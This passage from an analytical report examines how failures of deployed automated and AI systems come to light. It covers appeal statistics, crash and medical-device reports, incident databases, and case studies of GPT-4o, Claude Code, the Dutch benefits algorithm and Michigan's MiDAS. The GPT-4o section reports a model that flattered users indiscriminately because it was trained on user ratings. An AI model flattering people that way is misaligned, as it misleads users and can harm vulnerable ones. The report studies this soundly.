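Narrowing the range requires an assumption or more data. If people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, no more than 80% of the unappealed refusals should be wrong, which lowers the upper limit from 98% to 80%. But that assumption may be false, since the sickest patients may have strong cases but lack the energy to appeal. A better method is to have independent doctors review a random sample of the 900. If they reviewed 100 and found 30 wrongful refusals, the estimate for all 1,000 would be 35%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

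Even the lower limit may be too high. KFF notes that a successful appeal may mean that the original request lacked the required documents. In that case, the insurer made a reasonable decision on an incomplete file, and the reversal doesn't show that the reviewer or the software made a mistake. If half of the 80 successful appeals were of this kind, the lower limit would fall to 4%. The patient may have had to wait for treatment whether or not the denial was a mistake.

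A high success rate for appeals can also be misleading about where the problems are. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of refusals of medical equipment in 2022, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6% of refusals of ambulance transport, and 26.3% succeeded. Equipment refusals look much worse by success rate, but only about 1% of them were successfully appealed, compared with 5% of ambulance refusals. Neither measure shows which type of refusal was wrong more often, because nobody reviewed the refusals that weren't appealed.

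The appeals process affects how often refusals are overturned. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed in 2025. The figure was 47% for Medicaid plans run by private insurers, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to check appeals more carefully. A programme with a better appeals process could therefore appear to make more mistakes.

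The 67% does not show that refusals improved after 2024, because it covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers. It is also less informative than the older figures, because the new rules require insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports 0% need not disclose whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed. Without the number of appeals, outsiders cannot calculate even the wide range in the table.

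### Crash reports

Some reporting systems rely on companies rather than victims. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers both self-driving systems and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a self-driving vehicle's crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and, for example, an airbag went off, someone went to hospital, a pedestrian was struck or there was enough property damage. The threshold for driver assistance is higher.

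These reports are unusually useful for two reasons. A crash is hard to overlook because it leaves damage, sensor data and often another driver with a complaint. The company also doesn't have to judge whether its software was to blame, because its duty to report depends on whether the system was in use.

Collecting crash reports in one place can reveal a pattern across crashes that look unrelated. In October 2024, four crash reports led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system available in about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine relevant crashes. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the camera-based system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or warned the driver only just before impact. In March 2026, the agency moved the case to a more detailed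 engineering analysis.

The same investigation shows that compulsory reports can arrive late. One of the crashes, on November 28, 2023, killed someone, but Tesla did not report it until June 27, 2024, seven months later. The next day Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility, though the timing doesn't prove that the report prompted the work. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2025) asked why the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, and whether any reports were still outstanding.

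A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Private individuals own most cars with driver assistance, and some cars send little data back to the manufacturer, which may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer that collects better data can therefore appear less safe than one whose cars are more dangerous. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, urged NHTSA to ensure that no serious incident goes unreported simply because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicle data.

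#### From reports to comparisons

There are more reports than crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduced 3,773 filings on self-driving vehicles to 2,450 crashes. The other filings included updates, duplicates, crashes in parking lots and cases in which the self-driving system was off. IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by insurers, excluded 25% of unique records, for example because a person had been driving, and judged 78% of the remainder less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police. That left about 17 of every 100 unique records comparable with police data on human drivers.

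Even a clean count of crashes has to be divided by mileage to give a crash rate. If one company has ten crashes in a million miles and another has 40 in ten million, the second has four times as many crashes but a rate 60% lower. NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage, so most such comparisons are impossible. Of Jang's 2,450 crashes, 828 happened between 2021 and 2024 and 1,622 in 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. Self-driving fleets were also expanding into new cities, so the increase alone does not show that the cars became less safe. For Waymo, whose mileage is public, Jang cites an IIHS study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in the same areas. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes more generally that such reports are valuable for spotting incidents, but that counts without exposure data,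 such as mileage, mix a system's behaviour with the scale of its use.

The companies' descriptions of crashes also omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same reports. Each report combines standard fields, such as whether an airbag inflated, with the company's own description of events. Jang had an AI model read the descriptions and then compared its answers with the fields. At least 18 of 241 descriptions of injury crashes did not mention the injury, and at least 20 of 112 did not mention an airbag that had inflated. Of the 512 descriptions of crashes in which a police agency was involved, 237 did not mention the police.

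A company's wording can also affect who seems responsible. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other party. The AI model, working from the companies' descriptions, reached the same conclusion in only seven of them. Human readers might do better, but they would be working from the same text. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a description confidential, and IIHS wants the agency to stop them from redacting descriptions entirely.

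Some standard fields are also misleading. In 791 crashes only the self-driving vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the self-driving vehicle was usually the one hit. Jang attributes this to operators towing any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A researcher who treated every tow as a sign of a serious crash would overstate the severity.

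### Reports about AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also has compulsory reporting. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A malfunction counts if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury were it to happen again. For AI devices, it is much harder to tell that a reportable event has occurred:

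| | Self-driving vehicle | AI medical device |
|---|---|---|
| What people notice | A crash | Often nothing until the patient gets worse |
| Link to the AI | The system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash | Someone judges that the device malfunctioned or contributed to the harm |
| Missing figure needed for a rate | Miles driven | Number of times clinicians or patients used the device |

Suppose the tumour model from Google's glossary misses a tumour. The software runs normally, a radiologist signs the report and the patient goes home. If another doctor finds the cancer a year later, the FDA will receive a report only if somebody retrieves the old scan, discovers that AI analysed it, and decides that the miss was a malfunction rather than an expected error of an imperfect model.

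*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the FDA's categories suit hardware better than AI. "Malfunction" clearly covers a hip implant that breaks, but it doesn't easily cover an AI device that works as designed and still performs badly because the patients differ from those in its training data, because conditions have changed, or because it works less well for one racial group.

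Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to the FDA's database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, or little more than one per device. Two types of product, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. (The paper attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product types account for only 82%.) These products may not be worse than the others, because, as the researchers point out, their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. The products' errors may also be easier to notice, since a patient can repeat a glucose reading and a laboratory can test a microbe again.

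None of the reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. The missing locations matter because an AI device may work well in one hospital and badly in another, and nobody can discover that from reports without a location. Manufacturers sometimes asked the user for more information and got no reply.

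The categories were unreliable as well. The database listed two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor. In one case the user's family told the company that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. An analyst who counted deaths without reading the descriptions would have attributed too many to the devices. The missed tumour in the example would lead to an underestimate instead.

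A low number of reports is hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse event, a lower rate than among comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, since software that analyses images cannot break inside a patient. But people may also fail to recognise harm caused by AI devices, and we cannot tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

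#### Recalls

Recalls show that manufacturers sometimes recognise a wrong output as a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, called 510(k). This route does not require manufacturers to test a device on patients beforehand. An earlier count, in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, typically 1.2 years after authorisation.

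Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found a higher risk of recall for devices with missing information on clinical studies. These findings suggest that patients and clinicians are discovering faults that a trial might have caught before the devices went on sale.

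Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But their devices may also be more widely used, which would give people more chances to notice faults, and the study did not adjust for this. It also left out software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls, so errors fixed in routine updates do not appear in the figures.

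### Public incident databases

The United States has no comparable national system for collecting reports on AI in general, although several organisations want one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Researchers therefore rely on public collections. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and most entries cite news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news headlines worldwide for AI incidents and hazards.

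Such collections are good evidence that a type of failure can happen. They also let researchers compare cases, as Wang and colleagues did with 695 incidents involving AI agents. But an incident usually has to interest a journalist before it is added to a collection. A robotaxi that drags a pedestrian makes headlines, while a wrongly refused loan is unlikely to, even if the same model has refused thousands of others.

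The databases also count very different things as one incident each. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the entries are typically news events with some connection to AI, often cases of misuse. In one entry from September 2026, a California police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, and in another, a man allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour. In both cases the technology may have worked as its makers intended. An entry's date can also be years later than the event. One entry added that month concerned a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest made the news in October 2022.

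For these reasons, the number of entries is a poor measure of how often AI fails. Suppose AI causes 1,000 serious harms every year, and journalists cover 5% of them one year and 10% the next. The database would gain 50 entries in the first year and 100 in the second, even though only the news coverage had changed. A researcher calculating a failure rate would need to know how often people used the system and what share of its failures became public, and the databases contain neither figure.

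### Incidents that investors never hear about

Companies' reports to investors are a possible second source, since American law requires listed companies to disclose information that matters to shareholders. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how many publicly known incidents appear in these reports. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

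| What the company's filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit or investigation, but not the incident itself | 3 |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only 1.3% of the incidents were specifically identifiable, and at most 2.3% had any substantive disclosure. The general language was also usually vague, and it matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

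Incidents tended to appear in the filings when they affected a company's accounts or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, disclosed charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that bought and resold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors disclosed a $478 million adjustment related to the suspension and restructuring of its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a substantive disclosure.

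The researchers may have missed some disclosures, but probably not many. They read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents without substantive disclosure and found nothing they had overlooked. By the rule of three, they probably missed disclosures for less than about 7.5% of the 300, or 23 incidents. Even if they missed that many, at least 90% of the incidents would have gone undisclosed.

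These results do not show that companies broke the law. Many incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, and no general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. Companies may have acknowledged incidents in blog posts or press releases, which the study did not search. Because the sample contains only incidents that had already become public, the study can't show how many failures companies know about that never reached the news, though it does show that a reader of these filings would be unlikely to learn of them.

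### Looking for patterns across many reports

Most of these systems treat reports one at a time. The CFPB, for instance, passes each consumer complaint to the financial company, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues propose a different approach called aggregated individual reporting. People who deal with a particular system report experiences that seem wrong to them, and an organisation combines the reports over time to look for patterns. It decides in advance what it will do if a pattern emerges. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity or regulator.

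The main advantage of pooling reports about decision systems is that no applicant has to prove that her own refusal was wrong. Suppose a charity collects reports of suspected discrimination from a bank's 10,000 loan applicants, 2,000 of whom belong to a minority group. It receives 40 reports from the minority (2%) and 60 from the other 8,000 applicants (0.75%), so the minority's reporting rate is 2.7 times as high. Each report on its own is weak evidence, but the difference is a reason to investigate the bank.

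The comparison depends on how willing each group is to report. If minority applicants are 2.7 times as likely to report the same experience, the difference disappears. If the charity assumes that one group is at most twice as likely as the other to report the same experience, it can conclude that problems are at least 1.3 times as common among minority applicants. It would also need to know how many people from each group applied, which the bank might not disclose.

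In vaccine safety, for example, the United States collects reports of possible side effects and checks whether any of them occurs unusually often after a particular vaccine. At first, doctors had only individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the reports showed that the risk was concentrated among younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysing the reports by demographic group from the start would have revealed this sooner.

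There is less experience with AI. Dai and colleagues know of no system in mainstream use that meets their full definition, but some projects have come close. Mozilla asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. FairFare pooled data on rideshare drivers' pay, which helped drivers organise and contributed to legislation.

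Social media sometimes serves the same purpose informally. In April 2025, users' posts about flattery from GPT-4o helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an update to the model. But those posts were funny or shocking enough to spread, and the problem affected people everywhere at once. A fault that affects few people or makes a dull story may never get as much attention.

One objection is that reporting takes effort. Google's developers rated only 0.6% of their coding assistant's replies, although a rating takes one click. A form that asks for documents and dates would put off many more people. A shorter form would attract more reports, but investigators would learn less from them about the cause. In one design that Dai and colleagues describe, people report only their demographic details, which is enough to detect a difference between groups but not to explain it.

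False reports are another danger, because organised groups already flood websites with fake reviews. In the lending example, minority applicants would have filed 15 reports if they had reported at the same rate as everyone else, so 25 false reports could create the entire difference. The charity could check a random sample of reports before acting, though it might need the bank's cooperation.

Even a clear pattern in the reports does not guarantee a repair. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's findings but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations because of them. Outsiders who collect reports often depend on grants, and several of their projects have closed.

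The hardest problem is that some victims don't know they have anything to report. Combining reports helps people who suspect a problem they can't prove, but it doesn't help a patient who never learns that a model ranked her too low for extra care, unless the same fault also affects someone who notices it.

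## Case reports: who found the failure and how long it took

A case report follows one failure from its first effects to its repair, so it can show where in the detection chain the delay occurred. For example, it can show whether nobody noticed the failure, or people noticed at once but nobody with the power to act believed them. Two of the four cases here involve conversational systems and two involve government benefit systems. Outsiders can rarely tell when someone able to act recognised a failure, so the lags below end at the operator's first attempt to correct it. They range from three days to about six years.

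### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ChatGPT began praising almost anything users told it. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the episode from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

The fault came from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals that score the model's answers in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which people rated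 flattering chatbots more highly.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but no test that counted towards the launch decision measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. In a trial with a small number of users, people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it.

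The release to all users began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came three days after the release began, and the older version was fully restored after about five.

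The trial had measured ratings and return visits, and flattery probably raises both. Once the update was public, people could also compare answers. A user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may well believe it, but she has less reason to after seeing the chatbot praise soggy cereal too.

#### The part that took months

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. It released GPT-5, a less flattering default model, in August, more than four months after the March update.

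Early signs of a more serious problem had appeared in March, when Altman and other executives received a flood of odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of these people may already have been ill, so the cases do not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. They do show that harm to a few very vulnerable users took far longer to come to light than ChatGPT's silly compliments to everyone else.

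### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In spring 2026 many of its users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Purpose | Problem | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Faster answers | Less capable work | March 4 to April 7 | 34 |
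| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Cheaper, faster return to a session | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | 15 |
| Word limits on the model's messages | Less wordy answers | Worse code | April 16 to April 20 | 4 |

Only part of the 34 days was detection lag. Anthropic had already found in its own tests that the lower setting gave slightly worse results, and a message in the program explained the change to users. The company misjudged how much they would mind. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company eventually restored the old default.

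The second change had a real bug, which was much harder to find. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can see why it made earlier edits. After a session had been idle for an hour, the bug deleted all but the latest piece of reasoning on every turn that followed. Claude then forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices. Some users also hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because deleting the reasoning stopped its servers from reusing stored work from earlier turns.

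The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displays reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

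The word limits passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured each line's effect with a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the limits.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of the tasks in a test suite and a change lowers this to 67%. By the formula given earlier for a doubling of errors, a developer needs about 1,500 tasks for an 80% chance of noticing. With 300 tasks, the developer would notice the drop only about three times in ten.

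#### How users' complaints became evidence

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Later the changes overlapped and affected different people at different times. The bug, for example, affected only people who left a session idle, and might have made the tool almost useless for those who did so often. Together, the reports described a vague and inconsistent decline with no obvious single cause.

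Some users did the analysis themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. The symptoms she reported closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified, though Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, thanked one user for a detailed analysis but replied that a change the user suspected only hid the reasoning from the screen and did not affect the reasoning itself.

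Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open about the problems. In its own account, the company says that people who sent feedback through the program or posted reproducible examples ultimately made it possible to find and fix the faults.

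The size of the decline remains unclear. Nolan reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The 3% figure comes from one test of one change, while TrustedSec combined defects, security problems and task completion in its own work.

A similar failure had occurred at Anthropic in the summer of 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes a routing error that, from August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints jumped when the traffic change took effect, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Users sent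 to a wrong server were likely to stay on it, so some got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The incident record, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fix to September 4, 30 days after the error began. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic reversed it after eight days. A third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, sometimes made the model skip the most likely next word. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

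### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and calculates the exact amount later. For years it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded the money back. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes the case of Chermaine Leysner, a student with three young children. In 2012 she received a letter demanding that she repay all her benefits since 2008, a total of more than €100,000. She thought it was a big mistake, but the ordeal lasted nine years.

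#### What the model did

Leysner's letter came before the algorithm the scandal is now known for. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) dates the tax authority's risk-classification model to 2013. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious ones. One indicator was citizenship, and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. A high score immediately suspended payments and triggered a check by an official, who could not see what had produced the score.

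The model selected whom to check, but rules and officials determined what happened next. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach under which one missing signature could cost a family a year's benefits. If the authority labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and denied them a personal repayment plan.

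The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency. Officials assumed that about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no figures to support this. In one case, known as CAF 11, they pursued the parents even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency. A better model would not have prevented these actions. Amnesty International likewise calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

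If the authority's zero-tolerance decisions became training examples, they may also have damaged the model. A form with a trivial mistake would have counted as an incorrect application, and the model would have learned to flag more people who make such mistakes.

#### Why the warnings failed

Manual review and the courts should both have caught the wrongful accusations. In 2009 the government's own lawyer had advised that the authority could reduce a benefit in proportion to the error, and had called the stricter reading only "arguable". The authority chose the stricter reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted it until October 2019. Parents who appealed therefore often lost, which made the system appear to work well when judged by its record in court.

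Warnings had reached the government much earlier:

| Date | Warning or finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Ministry officials call full repayment a very severe penalty for parents misled by offers of free childcare | Rules unchanged |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Victims write to the minister responsible for childcare | Rules unchanged |
| March 2017 | An internal memo on CAF 11 describes the authority's errors and argues for compensation | Nobody passes it to the responsible state secretary |
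| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families | The government regards the case as isolated |
| June 2019 | A new state secretary learns that officials had wrongly viewed the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters | Similar cases come to light over the summer |
| October 2019 | The Council of State rejects "all or nothing" | The cabinet ends the approach in December |

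Outsiders kept pursuing the case. Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* says the lawyer Eva González Pérez used crucial internal documents to expose the scandal. The journalist Jan Kleinnijenhuis, who covered it for the newspaper *Trouw*, said it all started with her. The press had also helped cause the problem. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a second parliamentary inquiry found that journalists and members of parliament had created a hype about fraud.

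The model stayed hidden longer than the wrongful accusations. Parents knew they had not committed fraud, but they did not know that a computer had scored them or that citizenship affected the score. The public learned of the algorithm in 2019. By July 2020, the model had been in use for about seven years. That month the Dutch data protection authority, which had the power to investigate the tax authority, found that the use of nationality had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

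The number of victims is still unknown. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to seven people closely involved, at least 20,000 of them were not victims. Many received money because they said the tax authority had stopped their benefits without sending a letter. Records of such letters existed, but the government assumed they were incomplete and believed the parents. The finance ministry has not explicitly denied the claims and argues that only a review of every file could settle the number.

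### Michigan's MiDAS system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began processing unemployment claims in October 2013. It decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. MiDAS was not a learned model, so its mistakes did not come from training, but the people it accused faced the same obstacles that people accused by an AI model would.

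Some errors arose because employers report wages by quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Software that spreads this evenly will show her earning $500 a week while she was unemployed, which looks like fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another cause, which the Detroit Free Press found through a public-records request. The $47 million system often accused people using incomplete information because of a fault in importing data.

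MiDAS ran for almost two years without active human oversight. The remaining safeguard was an appeal, but people had only 30 days to contest a finding, and Michigan Public (2016) reports that many were never notified. If they missed the deadline, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. Theresa Martin told Northern Express (*Unemployed and Under Attack*, 2016) that she simply got a bill in the mail for almost $9,000.

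The accused, their lawyers and local reporters made the problem public. According to Bridge Michigan, Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, exposed flaws in MiDAS, and a later governor put him in charge of the agency. The lawyer Jennifer Lord sued the state in 2015. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) notes that the station had reported for a year on innocent people with huge fines, and that the agency promised in autumn 2015 to start having employees double-check the system's findings. In 2016 the state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings had survived an appeal.

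#### What the reviews found

A member of Congress, Sander Levin, pressed for a review of every case. A first review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged by itself, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports. That is the figure most often quoted for MiDAS. The final review, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered more cases and gave lower rates:

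| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

Even with an investigator, 44% of findings were wrong. The gap between that rate and 85% suggests that investigators helped, but doesn't prove it, because the system may have sent them different kinds of cases.

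Most people whose fraud determinations were reversed had still received too much in benefits, but had not intended to commit fraud. An interim account, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found no overpayment in 5% of reversals. The system was therefore much worse at identifying fraud than overpayments, and "93% wrong" applies only to fraud.

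The final review is unusual because it covered people who had never appealed. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. If 92% of those appeals succeeded, in line with the Auditor General's figure, the appeals alone would show only that between 7% and 99% of all the fraud findings were wrong. Adding the reviewed cases puts the figure at about 72%. Medicare's appeal figures leave the same kind of uncertainty, and nobody has resolved it by reviewing the refusals that patients did not appeal.

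The fully automated period lasted about 22 months, from October 2013 to August 2015. The first official estimate of the error rate came in December 2016, more than three years after the start, and the final review followed in August 2017. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The review may have left some people out. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a state lawyer disclosed in court that MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims going back another six years.

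### What explains the different lags

| Case | Checks that missed the failure | Who noticed | How the cause came out | Time to first correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Automated tests, user trial | Some staff, then users | The company re-examined its training changes | 3 days |
| Claude Code | Code review, software tests, staff use | Users | Engineers used reproducible examples and broader tests | 34, 15 and 4 days |
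| MiDAS | Little human review, and appeals that few people used | Claimants, lawyers, reporters, the state auditor | Records requests and case reviews | About 2 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Manual review, courts | Parents, a lawyer, officials, the Ombudsman, reporters | Official inquiries | About 6 years from the model's introduction |

One explanation for the pattern is that a failure comes to light quickly if the people it affects can see it and others believe them. Whether those people could see the failure does not distinguish the fast cases from the slow ones. Leysner and Martin saw something wrong as soon as they opened their letters. They were better placed to spot an error than a rejected loan applicant, because they knew whether they had tried to cheat.

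The Dutch parents had no way to convince anyone else of the error. The tax authority consistently refused to tell them which information it considered false, so they could not refute it. A ChatGPT user could post a screenshot, and any reader could put a similar question to the chatbot.

It is more useful to ask whether an outsider could have reproduced the error without taking the victim's word for it than whether the victim was believed. If the only evidence that officials did not believe parents is that they took six years to act, citing disbelief just restates the delay. Reproducibility can be judged without knowing how the case ended, and it is consistent with several comparisons within the same company. Anthropic reversed the bug that produced Thai and Chinese characters after eight days, but took 30 days to reverse the routing error, whose effects looked like ordinary bad answers. OpenAI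 responded to publicly visible flattery in three days, but took months to address the harm to vulnerable users in private conversations.

Claude Code's lower reasoning setting stayed in place for 34 days, longer than the bug that staff struggled to reproduce, even though anyone could switch the setting back and compare the results. Anthropic knew about the effect and had decided to accept it.

#### The number of users

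OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A system with more users produces more reports, which probably helps explain why the public noticed within hours what a small trial had missed. But having so many users did not make the crises among vulnerable users visible any sooner.

The benefit systems handled enough cases for someone to find their errors. MiDAS made roughly 34,000 wrong fraud findings by computer alone in 22 months, or about 50 a day. If the early findings were like the later ones, an auditor who checked 100 of them at random in the first month would have found about 85 wrong. But the agency had no routine for checking its cases.

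#### Commercial pressure

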